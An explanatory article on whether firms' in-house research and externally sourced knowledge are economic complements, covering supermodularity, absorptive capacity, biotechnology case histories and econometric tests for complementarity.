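# Complementarity between in-house research and external knowledge sourcing

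## What does it mean for in-house research and outside knowledge to be complements?

In the economics of innovation, the complementarity hypothesis holds that a firm's in-house research and the knowledge it obtains from outside each raise the added return from the other. If each lowered the other's added return, they would be substitutes. In-house research means research and development (R&D) that a firm does with its own staff. External knowledge sourcing means obtaining knowledge from outside the firm by licence, contract, cooperation, acquisition or hiring, or by reading what others have published. In a much-cited test, *In Search of Complementarity in Innovation Strategy*, Cassiman and Veugelers (2006) concluded that the two are complements, though to a degree that varies with the firm's circumstances.

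American companies spend far more on R&D they perform themselves than on R&D they pay others to perform. NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science and engineering, surveys them every year. According to its *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*, in 2023 they spent $635.5 billion on domestic R&D that they both paid for and performed, and $45.3 billion on domestic R&D that they paid others to perform. The outside R&D was about 7% of the total, with $37.5 billion going to contract research and $7.8 billion to collaborative projects. These sums understate how much knowledge comes from outside, because the in-house figure includes $4.0 billion in royalties and licence fees, and companies can learn from competitors' patents without paying for the R&D behind them.

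### How firms obtain outside knowledge

The routes differ in what the firm pays, what it has to agree in advance and how closely it deals with the source. The OECD's *Business innovation and knowledge flows* (2018) makes a useful first division between knowledge that already exists and knowledge that someone has yet to produce. The chapter is part of the Oslo Manual, the international guide to measuring innovation.

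A licence is the standard way to obtain existing knowledge. The firm pays a fee or a royalty for the right to use a patent or other protected material, and may never need to meet the inventor. This works well for codified knowledge, which can be recorded in a formula, a database or an article. Tacit knowledge may exist only in the heads of the people who use it, so a licensee sometimes needs the licensor's help as well as the patent.

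In contract research, a firm pays a supplier to produce knowledge that does not exist yet. The firm describes what it wants, and the two sides must agree beforehand who will own the results, without knowing how the work will turn out. Here too, they can have little contact beyond the specification at the start and the report at the end.

In a joint project the partners work together throughout. The OECD distinguishes co-operation, where one party may just give the other a detailed specification of its needs, from collaboration, where the parties define the problem together and all contribute to solving it. In ordinary usage "cooperation" covers both. Partners may compensate each other with services, other knowledge or shared ownership of the resulting patents instead of money. They may also lend each other staff, which is one of the better ways to pass on unwritten knowledge.

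A firm can also bring an outside source of knowledge in-house. If it buys another company for its technology, it pays for the whole business and gets the patents and any researchers who choose to stay. It can do the same on a smaller scale by hiring a specialist.

Finally, firms gain a great deal of knowledge without buying it or signing an agreement. Their staff read journals and patent filings, talk to people at conferences or take a competitor's product apart. The expense is the time of people who can find the right material and understand it.

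Econometric studies usually reduce all this to two categories, "make" for in-house research and "buy" for outside knowledge a firm pays for. *In Search of Complementarity in the Innovation Strategy* (Cassiman and Veugelers, 2002), an earlier working-paper version of their study, counted a firm as buying if it licensed technology, contracted for technology or technical advice, acquired a company for its technology, or hired away skilled staff. It left out equipment purchases, mainly because so many firms reported them. The category also excludes reading published work for free, so results about "buy" don't necessarily apply to the use of published work.

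All of these routes require someone inside the firm who can tell a useful result from a useless one. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, assumed that firms invest in R&D both to generate innovations and to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) discusses the second purpose at length. Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it to commercial ends. It depends largely on what the firm already knows about related matters. Firms acquire much of it as a by-product of their own R&D, though manufacturing experience and technical training add to it. A firm can buy only some of it by hiring people or engaging consultants, because part of the necessary knowledge concerns the firm's own products, routines and needs, which newcomers take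 time to learn. Absorptive capacity is thus a reason to expect in-house research and outside knowledge to be complements, but a laboratory may also duplicate what the firm could have bought, which is a reason to expect them to be substitutes.

### The definition for two yes-or-no choices

Take a firm that must decide whether to do research in-house and whether to buy outside knowledge. It has four options. Write P for the payoff from each. Make and buy are complements if

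P(both) − P(buy only) ≥ P(make only) − P(neither)

The left side is what in-house research adds for a firm that already buys outside knowledge, and the right side is what it adds for a firm that does not. If the left side is smaller than the right, the two activities are substitutes. If the sides are equal, each activity is worth the same with or without the other, a borderline case that the "≥" sign includes.

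The numbers in this example are invented. Let P be the percentage of a firm's sales that comes from new products, which is close to the measure Cassiman and Veugelers used.

| | Does not buy | Buys |
|---|---|---|
| **No in-house research** | 10 | 12 |
| **In-house research** | 14 | 20 |

In-house research raises the share by 8 points (from 12 to 20) for a firm that buys outside knowledge and by 4 points (from 10 to 14) for a firm that does not. The two are complements because the gain from in-house research is larger when the firm also buys outside knowledge.

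The comparison gives the same result the other way round. Buying adds 6 points for a firm with a laboratory and 2 for a firm without one, which is again a gap of 4 points. The two gaps must be equal because both comparisons rearrange to the same sum, 20 − 12 − 14 + 10. Complementarity is therefore always symmetric. If a laboratory helps a firm make use of a licence, the licence also makes the laboratory more valuable, even if the laboratory's own projects never draw on the licensed technology.

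If the bottom right figure were 15 instead of 20, in-house research would add 3 points for a firm that buys outside knowledge and 4 for a firm that does not, so make and buy would be substitutes. Doing both would still give the highest figure in the table, because the second activity still helps, though less than it would alone.

### Amounts instead of yes or no

Firms also decide how much to spend. Let m be the amount of in-house research and b the amount of outside knowledge a firm buys. If P changes smoothly with both, they are complements when

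∂²P/∂m∂b ≥ 0

In words, the return to a little more in-house research does not fall as the firm buys more, and vice versa. Economists call this expression the cross-partial derivative. The table corresponds to the formula P = 10 + 4m + 2b + 4mb, where m and b are each 0 or 1. Its cross-partial derivative is 4, the coefficient on mb, which equals the gap above. In the version with 15 in the last cell, that coefficient is −1.

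In-house and outside knowledge are substitutes if, for example, they are interchangeable, so that only the total m + b matters, and each further unit of knowledge is worth less than the one before. Every licence the firm buys then lowers the value of the next in-house project, so the cross-partial derivative is negative. For the two to be complements, each kind of knowledge must raise the value of the other in a way that more of the same kind would not.

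The general name for the property is supermodularity. The mathematics goes back to unpublished work by Donald Topkis and Arthur Veinott in the 1960s, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts brought it into the economics of the firm. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, used it to explain why new technology, flexible production and new forms of organisation tend to arrive in factories as a package. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, gave the definition in a form that covers any number of activities. A payoff function f is supermodular if, for any two plans x and y,

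f(x) − f(x ∧ y) ≤ f(x ∨ y) − f(y)

Here x ∧ y is the plan that takes the lower level of each activity from x and y, and x ∨ y is the plan that takes the higher level of each. If x is "make only" and y is "buy only", then x ∧ y is "neither", x ∨ y is "both", and the formula becomes the four-cell inequality.

This sense of the word differs from the one in elementary price theory, where two inputs are complements if a rise in the price of one reduces the use of the other. Milgrom and Roberts preferred the broader notion, which they credit to the economist Francis Edgeworth, because it doesn't require prices or quantities that vary continuously. It suits research strategy because calculus is little use for analyzing a yes-or-no choice such as whether to have a laboratory.

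When two activities are complements, a firm can lose by starting either one alone and still gain by starting both. If the laboratory costs 5 points and buying costs 3, the net payoffs from the first table are 10 for neither, 9 for make only, 9 for buy only and 12 for both. Milgrom and Roberts used this pattern to explain why companies that copied single elements of Japanese management were so often disappointed. The costs do not affect whether the activities are complements, since the laboratory's 5 points come off both sides of the inequality and cancel. They could affect it if the cost of one activity depended on the other, for instance if the same few managers had to supervise both.

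### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Firms should do both" means that doing both has the highest of the four net payoffs. This can be true even when make and buy are substitutes, as in the version of the table with 15 in the last cell, provided the costs are small. When they are complements, high costs can still make doing both worse than doing neither. If the cost of the laboratory rises to 7 points and the cost of buying to 5, the net payoffs in the first table are 10 for neither, 7 for either alone and 8 for both. The firm should then do neither, even though make and buy are as complementary as before.

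The claim that firms doing both perform better compares different firms. The table describes one firm under four policies, but a survey shows each firm under only one. Well-managed firms may be more likely both to run a laboratory and to buy technology, and they would probably sell more new products whatever they did. The group doing both would then perform better even if the two activities had no effect on each other. Economists call such differences between firms unobserved heterogeneity when the data do not record them, and much of the statistical work on complementarity is an attempt to account for them.

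Showing that the two are complements requires all four payoffs, because the claim compares what in-house research adds for a firm that buys outside knowledge with what it adds for one that does not. Knowing that "both" scores 20 and "make only" scores 14 is not enough. If "buy only" scored 17 instead of 12, in-house research would add 3 points for a firm that buys and 4 for one that does not, so the two would be substitutes even though "both" still scored 20.

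Complementarity also does not imply that firms will adopt two activities at the same time. *Optimal Adoption of Complementary Technologies* (2000) shows that a firm may do best to upgrade two highly complementary inputs at different dates if each upgrade carries a fixed cost. A firm observed between those dates would look as if it had chosen only one of the two.

### Why it matters for a firm that may close its laboratory

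The managers of a firm that does both are deciding whether to close its laboratory and rely on bought research. The laboratory again costs 5 points and buying costs 3. If they valued the laboratory on its own, they would credit it with 4 points, the difference between "make only" and "neither", and close it because it costs 5. If the activities are substitutes, as in the second version of the table, closing it is right, because the firm gives up 3 points and saves 5. If they are complements, as in the first version, closing it is a mistake, because the firm gives up 8 points to save 5.

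In the complementary case, closing the laboratory also makes bought research unprofitable. The licences and contracts were worth 6 points while the laboratory existed, but without it they are worth 2, which is less than the 3 they cost. The managers may well have expected to gain as much from buying technology as their rivals do, but the rivals' experience is a poor guide if those rivals have laboratories.

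The table also leaves out time, and reopening a laboratory may take more than paying its running costs again. Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm which stops investing in its absorptive capacity in a fast-moving field may never again be able to use new knowledge from that field, however valuable the knowledge is. This "lockout" happens because the firm no longer notices the developments that would prompt it to invest again, and if it does notice them, it has to build its expertise from a lower base and at a higher cost. This is a theoretical argument, and how strongly it applies depends on how hard the outside knowledge is to use. Cohen and Levinthal allowed for an extreme case in which a firm can take in outside knowledge without any specialised expertise. The firm's own R&D then adds nothing to its absorptive capacity, so it could close its laboratory and lose only what the laboratory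 would have discovered.

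## Why would a firm's own research make outside research more valuable to it?

Absorptive capacity covers several things a firm's researchers can do with other people's work. They can pick out promising projects, turn an unfinished result into a product, add results of their own, or get to know the scientists who produced the work. Many of the standard cases come from the late 1970s and the 1980s, when large drug companies began dealing with the first biotechnology start-ups. Professors founded many of these small firms, whose main asset was their researchers' knowledge.

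### Screening

A firm that buys research usually has to commit money before anyone knows whether the research will lead to a product. In *The Division of Innovative Labor in Biotechnology*, Arora and Gambardella (1995) describe what a start-up typically offered a drug company. The start-up might have made bacteria produce a protein connected with some disease, or found a better way to separate a protein from the rest of a cell culture. The drug company paid for any further research and could then license the result. Arora and Gambardella compare this to buying an option, because the company paid a fairly small sum, at most 5–10% of the cost of introducing a drug, for the right to develop the project later without having to do so.

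A company has to judge which of these options are worth buying. In biotechnology, much of the relevant information was scientific, so Arora and Gambardella argue that a company needed its own scientists to assess it. They build on the economist Nathan Rosenberg, who argued in 1990 that firms need in-house basic research to follow developments elsewhere.

Two sets of acquisitions in 1986 illustrate the difference this could make. Eli Lilly, one of the most research-intensive drug companies in the world, bought Hybritech, a specialist in monoclonal antibodies (identical antibodies that all bind to the same target). Lilly had started its own biotechnology research early, so it was adding a speciality in a field it already knew and was well placed to judge what Hybritech would contribute. Bristol-Myers, which was strong in marketing but did less research, bought Genetic Systems and Oncogen to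 acquire general competence in biotechnology. By the same reasoning, it was less able to judge their value. Arora and Gambardella do not compare how the purchases turned out, so these cases illustrate the argument without testing it. Bristol-Myers also bought research because it had too little of its own, which is one reason to expect firms to substitute outside research for in-house research.

Choosing among outside research projects is hard even for a company that knows the field. Lilly already sold insulin from cattle and pigs when several teams were trying to make bacteria produce the human version. According to Stern's *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (1995), Lilly reached a funding agreement with a team at the University of California, San Francisco, in August 1978. On August 24, a rival team working for Genentech, a start-up, became the first to produce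 human insulin in bacteria. Lilly signed an agreement with Genentech shortly afterwards.

### Use

Once Genentech had bacteria that made human insulin, its researchers spent much of 1979 raising the yield. The bacteria had been making each part of the insulin molecule attached to a much larger protein, and the researchers replaced that protein with a smaller one so that each cell could produce more insulin. Lilly then built pilot plants and took the product through approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, which was easier because of its long experience with animal insulin. Lilly began selling the product in 1983, and Stern reports that by the mid-1990s it had over 60% of US insulin sales.

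A company with no experience of drug development would have gained much less from the same agreement. Few start-ups could have developed drugs themselves, because clinical trials were long and expensive and most start-ups lacked both the money and the organisation to run them.

But most of what Lilly added was engineering, clinical and regulatory skill, which a company could in principle keep even if it closed its research laboratory. The case therefore shows that in-house development made outside research more valuable, but not how much in-house research mattered. *Costly Information in Firm Transformation, Exit, or Persistent Failure*, a study of how established drug companies responded to biotechnology, reports that companies that had spent more on R&D before the new techniques arrived were more likely to adopt them successfully, and likely to do so earlier. This fits the idea that earlier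 research helps a firm use outside discoveries, although R&D spending also includes development.

### Why better screening can mean fewer deals

In *Evaluating technological information and utilizing it*, Arora and Gambardella (1994) distinguished the ability to evaluate outside projects from the ability to use them. Their theory predicts that a company better at using projects will sign more deals, while one better at evaluating them will sign fewer deals, but with higher expected value.

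An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten start-ups each offer a drug company a project, and a link with any one of them costs $10 million. After development costs, three projects would be worth $60 million each to the company, three would be worth $8 million each, and four would be worth nothing because the company would drop them.

| Drug company | Links it signs | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell the projects apart | 10 | $104 million |
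| Can tell them apart | 3 | $150 million |
| Can tell them apart and gets 50% more value from each | 6 | $246 million |

The first company signs with everyone because the average project is worth $20.4 million, about twice what a link costs. The second signs only the three best, giving up $24 million from the middling projects but saving $70 million on links. The third also signs the middling projects because each is now worth $12 million, enough to cover the cost of a link.

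In this example, the effect of screening depends on links being cheap. If each link cost $25 million, the average project would no longer be worth the price, so the first company would sign none, while the second would still sign three. Better screening would then lead to more deals. It therefore matters that the typical link cost little compared with introducing a drug.

The example also shows that the number of deals is a poor guide to complementarity. Being able to tell the projects apart is worth $46 million to a company that deals with start-ups and nothing to one that never deals with outsiders. The ability to screen and the use of outside projects are therefore complements under the four-payoff definition, even though the better screener signs fewer deals.

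Arora and Gambardella's 1995 chapter describes the test of this theory on the 26 largest US pharmaceutical companies. They measured the ability to use outside projects in two ways, both meant to capture technological capability. One was R&D spending as a share of sales, on the reasoning that a research-intensive company of this size would also have the marketing and distribution to sell what it developed. The other was the company's stock of US biotechnology patent applications. They measured the ability to evaluate outside projects by the stock of scientific papers by the company's staff, divided by its sales. They related these measures to the number of agreements each company had with biotechnology start-ups, excluding minority stakes and acquisitions.

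As predicted, firms with greater technological capability had more agreements, and those with greater scientific capability had fewer. Agreements with universities and other research institutions did not follow this pattern. The paper's explanation is that companies use university agreements to gain access to knowledge and build their own competence, so these agreements are less like options on a project.

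The result for scientific papers is harder to interpret. A company with excellent scientists may sign few agreements because it chooses well, as the theory holds, or because it already has enough ideas. The second explanation would make in-house and outside research substitutes, and it would produce the same negative sign. Arora and Gambardella mention that Merck, which was strong in both abilities, might have few alliances because it already had plenty of products in development. They also discuss Gary Pisano's 1990 study of 92 biotechnology projects, which found that drug companies were more likely to keep a project in-house if they had already done more projects of their own in that therapeutic area. Arora and Gambardella reply that start-ups initiated most new projects, so drug companies were seldom choosing whether to contract out their own. They add that some of the earliest companies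 to do biotechnology research, such as Lilly, Johnson & Johnson and Monsanto, also led in forming alliances.

The value of the deals would separate the two explanations. If the scientifically strong companies were choosing better, they should have had more successful drugs per agreement. The test counted the agreements each company signed but did not measure their results. The sample of 26 companies is also small for telling apart three measures that probably overlap.

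### Combining outside results with the firm's own

Sometimes the firm and the outsider each have only part of an invention and must combine their results to complete it. Genentech, here the firm obtaining outside knowledge, developed insulin this way. It specialized in cloning, which means inserting a gene into bacteria that then copy it. The outside knowledge came from Keiichi Itakura, an organic chemist at the City of Hope medical center whose team could build DNA from chemicals.

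In Stern's account, David Goeddel of Genentech worked with Itakura's team to assemble the DNA for each of insulin's two chains separately. Goeddel then put this DNA into plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry a gene into a bacterium. The bacteria produced the two chains, each attached to a larger protein. The researchers released each chain by breaking a link that Arthur Riggs had designed, purified the chains repeatedly, and joined them into insulin.

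Rival teams at Harvard and UCSF planned to copy the insulin gene from natural human material instead of using synthetic DNA. US safety rules for such experiments were so strict that the Harvard team went to a military research centre in England and a UCSF researcher went to a Lilly facility in France. Neither succeeded, partly because their materials had been contaminated during preparation or travel. Genentech could work with synthetic DNA at home, and did its cloning in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco. The chemists' DNA and Genentech's own cloning skills therefore made each other more valuable to the firm.

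### Access to scientific circles

Anyone can read a published paper, but scientists also learn from each other in conversation, and a company may have to contribute something before it can benefit. In *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery*, Cockburn and Henderson (1998) describe how drug companies get access to publicly funded science by doing basic research in-house and giving their staff incentives to publish. Some companies also maintain wide outside connections, which Cockburn and Henderson measured by counting the papers company scientists coauthored with publicly funded researchers.

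In *Like Stars*, Baruffaldi and Poege (2024) tested whether companies learn from the conferences they take part in, using data on 6,846 computer science conferences between 1996 and 2010. A company counted as taking part if its staff presented a paper or it sponsored the conference. They paired each company with the papers at its conference and with papers from similar conferences where it was absent, then checked whether the company's patents cited each paper within five years.

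Companies and academics with the same interests tend to choose the same conferences, so a simple comparison could mislead. Airline routes help address this problem because scientists are more likely to present at a conference if they can fly there directly, and airlines do not choose routes based on which papers a company will find useful. Using these routes, Baruffaldi and Poege estimated that presenting a paper at a conference where the company took part raised the chance of a patent citation by 0.3 percentage points, a large effect given the average chance of 0.17%.

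The effect depended heavily on how much of its own research the company presented.

| How the company took part | Rise in the chance of a citation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One paper, no sponsorship | 0.0 (not significant) |
| Two to four papers, no sponsorship | 0.9 |
| Five or more papers, no sponsorship | 2.0 |
| Sponsorship only | 0.4 (not significant) |
| Sponsorship and at least one paper | 3.0 |

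The pattern was much the same among the 50 companies with the most scientists. Even they gained no significant benefit from a conference where they only presented one paper or only sponsored, so the table is unlikely to just reflect the difference between large and small laboratories.

This result could still reflect specialised knowledge, because companies choose where to present and probably present most in the fields they know best, where they would find other people's papers easiest to use. Baruffaldi and Poege could not rule this out, but they have some evidence that personal contact matters too. After a conference, companies were also more likely to write papers with the presenters and to cite their earlier work, which the companies could have read before. Which explanation is right makes little difference to the complementarity hypothesis, since in both cases the company gets more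 from outside research because it does its own. The study doesn't show whether the citations led to better products. It also concerns knowledge that is mostly free, so it isn't direct evidence about licences or contract research.

### What outside knowledge does for the laboratory

Because complementarity is symmetric, outside knowledge should also make a firm's own research more valuable. The firm's researchers can learn a new technique from outside work or find out which problems are worth working on.

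The UCSF insulin project shows how a technique can pass between laboratories, although both laboratories belonged to the university. William Rutter's group specialised in biochemistry and Howard Goodman's in molecular biology. Axel Ullrich of Goodman's group inserted the rat insulin gene into bacteria, but only after a member of Rutter's group had purified the genetic material, which nobody in Goodman's group could have done well enough. The collaboration taught the biochemists genetic engineering and the molecular biologists about purification, and Stern notes that both could use this knowledge in later research. Baruffaldi and Poege found something similar in companies. After a conference, a company's own scientific papers became more likely to cite the work presented there and more similar to it in content.

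If outside knowledge makes in-house research more productive, firms that obtain more of it should have reason to spend more on their own research. Veugelers (1997), in *Internal Research-and-Development Expenditures and External Technology Sourcing*, tested this on companies in Flanders that did R&D, controlling for size, diversification, ownership and technological opportunity. Cooperating with others on R&D led companies to spend more in-house, and so, to a lesser extent, did contracting R&D out, but only in companies with a full-time R&D department. Veugelers took such a department as a sign of absorptive capacity, so the result suggests that outside work stimulates in-house research only where a company has people who can build on it.

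The study also found an effect in the other direction, with companies that spent more on in-house research cooperating more often. One would expect both effects if the activities are complements. However, higher spending doesn't show that cooperation made in-house research more productive. A company that joins a cooperative project usually has to do its share of the work, which would raise its in-house spending even if its researchers learned nothing from their partners.

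### Links that make other links more valuable

Outside sources can also complement each other. Arora and Gambardella (1990) put forward this hypothesis in *Complementarity and External Linkages*. They studied 81 large US, European and Japanese chemical and pharmaceutical companies that were entering biotechnology, using a sample that covered 1983 to 1989.

Arora and Gambardella distinguish four kinds of link, each with a different purpose. Agreements with other firms, usually start-ups, were mostly for developing and selling a particular discovery. Research agreements with universities gave a company some familiarity with the basic science, a way to recruit scientists and sometimes the option to license the university's discoveries. A company that bought a minority stake in a start-up could follow its research closely and perhaps get ahead of rivals when there was something to sell. Acquiring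 a start-up outright brought its expertise into the company.

One kind of link between companies could help with another. In 1986 American Home Products bought 13.5% of California Biotechnology, and that year the two companies agreed to work together on heart drugs, veterinary drugs and drug delivery. The stake let American Home Products see more of its partner's research and also signaled good faith.

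Arora and Gambardella first showed that if any two kinds of link are complementary, companies' use of them will be positively correlated. They then found that use of the four kinds was positively correlated, even after controlling for company characteristics. Size and nationality explained little. Companies differed mainly in how many links they had, and less in which kinds they preferred.

These correlations do not test whether in-house research and outside knowledge are complements, because all four kinds of link are ways of obtaining knowledge from outside. The closest evidence comes from the control variables. Cassiman and Veugelers point out that companies with more patents, and so presumably more knowledge of their own, were more active in every kind of link. This agrees with the later result that companies with greater technological capability had more agreements. The evidence is weak,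 though, because unobserved differences between companies, such as how keen each was on biotechnology, could produce the same pattern.

Cassiman and Veugelers also object that none of this work directly tests complementarity, because it lacks data on performance. The correlations reflect what managers chose to do, so they are evidence about payoffs only if the managers chose well. Drug company managers in the 1980s had little experience of biotechnology, and some may have signed deals because their competitors did. A direct test would need a measure of performance, such as the number of new drugs.

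## How can complementarity be tested with data on firms?

Each firm in a survey appears with only one of the four combinations of make and buy, so economists have to compare different firms to test for complementarity. The two main methods are the adoption approach, which infers complementarity from which activities firms choose together, and the productivity approach, which compares the performance of firms that chose different combinations.

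### Which activities firms choose together

If make and buy are complements, a firm with a reason to do one has more reason to do the other. In the earlier example, the payoffs were 10 for neither, 14 for make only, 12 for buy only and 20 for both. Suppose a laboratory costs some firms 3 points and others 7, and buying costs some 1 point and others 5. The two costs are unrelated, so all four pairs of costs are equally common. The table shows which combination gives each kind of firm the highest net payoff. In the last column, the payoff for doing both is 16 instead of 20, which makes the two activities independent.

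| Cost of laboratory | Cost of buying | Best choice if complements | Best choice if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Both | Both |
| 3 | 5 | Both | Make only |
| 7 | 1 | Both | Buy only |
| 7 | 5 | Neither | Neither |

When in-house research and buying external knowledge are complements, every firm with a laboratory also buys, even though the costs of the two activities are unrelated. Firms with a laboratory are no more likely to buy than other firms when the activities are independent. The simplest test is therefore whether the two activities are positively correlated across firms. *Artificial intelligence as a complement to other innovation activities* still uses this approach, relying on correlations to judge whether AI complements R&D.

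However, the costs of the two activities may be related. Cassiman and Veugelers credit Arora's *Testing for complementarities in reduced-form regressions* (1996) with the point that a positive correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient for complementarity. Suppose some firms can raise money easily and face the low cost for both activities, while the rest face the high cost for both. Then only the top and bottom rows of the table apply, so firms do both activities or neither, and the correlation is perfect even in the independent case.

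The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the payoff from doing both is 17, so that make and buy are weakly complementary. Suppose also that firms with cheap laboratories always face expensive buying, and vice versa. Then only the firms in the two middle rows exist. Each firm does whichever activity is cheap for it, and no firm does both.

Researchers try to deal with this by controlling for characteristics such as size and industry. They often use a bivariate probit, which has one equation for whether a firm does in-house research and another for whether it buys knowledge from outside, and estimates the correlation between the parts of the two decisions that the equations leave unexplained. As Cassiman and Veugelers acknowledge, a remaining correlation could still come from an unrecorded characteristic or from a measurement error common to both answers.

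Miravete and Pernías (2010), in *Testing for complementarity when strategies are dichotomous*, showed that Arora's test cannot be extended to let two yes-or-no choices depend directly on each other, because the equations become incoherent. The firm in the bottom row of the table is an example. If it buys, a laboratory is worth 8 points and costs 7, so it should have one. If it doesn't buy, a laboratory is worth only 4, so it should not. Buying costs 5 and is worth 6 with a laboratory but only 2 without. "Both" and "neither" each satisfy the two equations, so the equations do not predict what the firm will do. Fares (2014), in *Using a multinomial probit to test for complementarity*, avoids this problem by modelling the choice among all four combinations. For this firm, "neither" gives 10 points and "both" gives 8, so the single answer is "neither". The model can also estimate complementarity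 separately from the correlation between unobserved factors.

### The exclusion test

A more demanding version of the adoption approach uses a factor that directly affects only one activity. Suppose the cost of a laboratory falls from 7 points to 3 for firms that face the high cost of buying. In the table, these firms move from the bottom row to the second. If make and buy are complements, the firms go from doing neither to doing both, even though buying is no cheaper than before. If the activities are independent, the firms open a laboratory but still don't buy. So if the two are complements, a factor that directly raises only make should also raise buy. This test assumes that the factor has no direct effect on buy, which economists call an exclusion restriction.

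Cassiman and Veugelers used a measure of how well firms could protect their innovations through secrecy, a head start over competitors or product complexity. Better protection makes a firm's own research more profitable, and they assumed that it had no direct effect on buying outside knowledge.

The test depends on that assumption, which is open to doubt. Where secrecy works well, competitors can also keep their technology secret. A firm that can no longer copy it for free may have to license it, which would increase technology buying even without complementarity. Cassiman and Veugelers acknowledge that there is little theory to guide the choice of such restrictions. Mohnen and Röller (2003), again following Arora, add in *Complementarities in Innovation Policy* that the test cannot separate interactions among more than two activities.

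### Comparing performance

The productivity approach estimates the four payoffs directly. Researchers sort firms into four groups that do not overlap and fit the regression

P = θ₀₀(neither) + θ₁₀(make only) + θ₀₁(buy only) + θ₁₁(both) + βX + ε

Each bracket equals 1 for firms in that group and 0 for all others. X stands for control variables such as size and industry, and ε for everything else that affects performance. Each θ is then a group's performance after allowing for the controls, and make and buy are complements if

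θ₁₁ − θ₀₁ ≥ θ₁₀ − θ₀₀

This is the same inequality as in the definition, with estimates in place of the true payoffs. Cassiman and Veugelers measured performance by the share of sales from new products instead of profit, partly because profit depends on many other things.

The test gives the average performance of each of the four groups equal weight, however few firms the group contains. Suppose that 140 of 200 firms do both, 40 only make, 10 only buy and 10 do neither, and that performance within each group has a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the estimated complementarity is about 10 points, so a true effect of 10 points would be hard to distinguish from zero. With 50 firms in each group, the standard error would be under 6 points. Strong complementarity can make the estimate less precise, because firms that choose well will then rarely do only one of the two activities.

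Firms that do neither can also distort the test. Innovation surveys often put most of their questions only to firms that innovate, so a firm in this group must have innovated without any research or knowledge purchases that the survey counted. If such firms have an unrecorded source of ideas, their performance will overstate what a firm gets from doing neither. Raising that payoff from 10 to 14 in the original example would raise the measured complementarity from 4 to 8.

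Researchers also have to choose a null hypothesis. Cantner and Savin (2014), in *Do Firms Benefit from Complementarity Effect in R&D*, criticise studies that take complementarity as the null and treat a failure to reject it as support. Tests on small or noisy samples seldom reject any null, so this procedure favours complementarity when the evidence is poor. It is safer to take no complementarity as the null and report complementarity only if that null is rejected.

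### How good management can look like complementarity

Suppose that performance is

10 + 4(make) + 2(buy) + 6(good management)

Suppose in-house research always adds 4 points and buying external knowledge always adds 2, whether or not the firm also does the other, so there is no complementarity. Suppose also that only good managers do both, and all of them do.

| | Does not buy | Buys |
|---|---|---|
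| **No in-house research** | 10 | 12 |
| **In-house research** | 14 | 22 |

The regression would give a complementarity of 22 − 12 − 14 + 10 = 6 points, all of which is due to good management. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. Adding a measure of management quality to the regression would not help either, because the well-managed firms are exactly the firms that do both activities. To separate the two effects, the data must include some well-managed firms that do only one activity, or some badly managed firms that do both.

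This error comes from unobserved factors that are especially common among firms that do both. Mohnen and Röller point out that an omitted factor can bias the estimated return to one activity without biasing the estimate of complementarity. If every firm with a laboratory were well managed, whether or not it bought external knowledge, the four figures would be 10, 20, 12 and 22. In-house research would seem to be worth 10 points instead of 4, but the estimated complementarity would correctly be zero.

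Heterogeneity can also hide complementarity. If good managers specialised in one activity, the make-only and buy-only groups would each gain the extra 6 points, and the data would not show a true complementarity of up to 12 points.

Researchers can be misled even by a factor they have measured if they control for it in the wrong way. Good managers, for example, may get more out of a laboratory as well as perform better in general. Masschelein and Moers (2020), in *Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices*, show that the regression must then let the return to each activity vary with the factor. Most studies in management accounting, their field, only add the factor as a separate term.

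### Estimating choices and performance together

The adoption approach also fails in the management example. Make and buy would be positively correlated because good managers do both, so both approaches would give the same wrong answer. Athey and Stern (1998) analysed the general problem in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*. The direction of the bias depends on whether the activities really are complements and on how the unobserved returns to one correlate with those to the other. They found plausible conditions under which several procedures err in similar ways, so agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it may seem.

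Their remedy is to estimate the equation for performance jointly with equations for the choice of each activity. Managers often act on knowledge about their own returns that researchers lack, so their choices carry information about those hidden returns. The data must contain variables that influence the choices but are uncorrelated with the hidden returns. Klein (2007), in *Athey on Organizational Complementarities*, describes the method as building "activity-specific instruments".

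A regional grant for hiring researchers might serve as an instrument for make, and a local tax on royalties as an instrument for buy. If grants and taxes alone determined firms' choices, good managers would be equally common in all four groups. With half the firms in each group well managed, the four figures would be 13, 17, 15 and 19, and the estimated complementarity would correctly be zero.

Researchers can also use the joint model to check the adoption approach's assumption that managers choose well. If managers maximise profit, the payoffs in the performance equation should also explain their choices. In a passage Klein quotes, Athey and Stern say that their model can accommodate theories in which managers are systematically misinformed about the benefits of what they do. Klein notes that their paper has no empirical application.

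Good instruments are hard to find. Cassiman and Veugelers used a two-step version of this method, first predicting each firm's choices and then using the predictions in the performance regression. They warn that poor predictions will make the estimates too noisy to be informative. Mohnen and Röller tried instruments to check whether innovation was affecting the obstacles that firms reported, but admitted that many of the instruments were probably unsuitable. All of them came from the same innovation survey, because the public version of the data averaged firms in groups of three and could not be linked to other records.

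Panel data, which follow the same firms over time, offer another partial solution because researchers can compare each firm with itself and so remove any difference between firms that stays constant. In the example, a well-managed firm that goes from make only to both would rise from 20 to 22, which correctly shows that buying adds 2 points. But if a new manager improves the firm in the same year that it starts buying technology, researchers will attribute the manager's effect to buying. The method also works only for firms that change what they do, and Cassiman and Veugelers observe that most companies keep the same strategy for a long time. Nor does removing constant differences help if managers differ in how much they can get out of each activity.

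Miravete and Pernías (2006), in *Innovation Complementarity and Scale of Production*, built a model to distinguish complementarity from correlation caused by unobserved differences between firms, and applied it to Spanish makers of ceramic tiles. In a working-paper version, Miravete and Pernías (2004) reported that product and process innovation were complements, and that technology and these differences both contributed significantly to the relationship, whereas a simple correlation would have combined their effects.

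### Which approach is more reliable

The adoption approach works best if firms choose well, whereas the productivity approach needs some firms to choose badly. If every firm does what is best for it, the firms without a laboratory are the ones that would have gained little from having one, so comparing them with the other firms doesn't reveal what those firms would lose by closing theirs.

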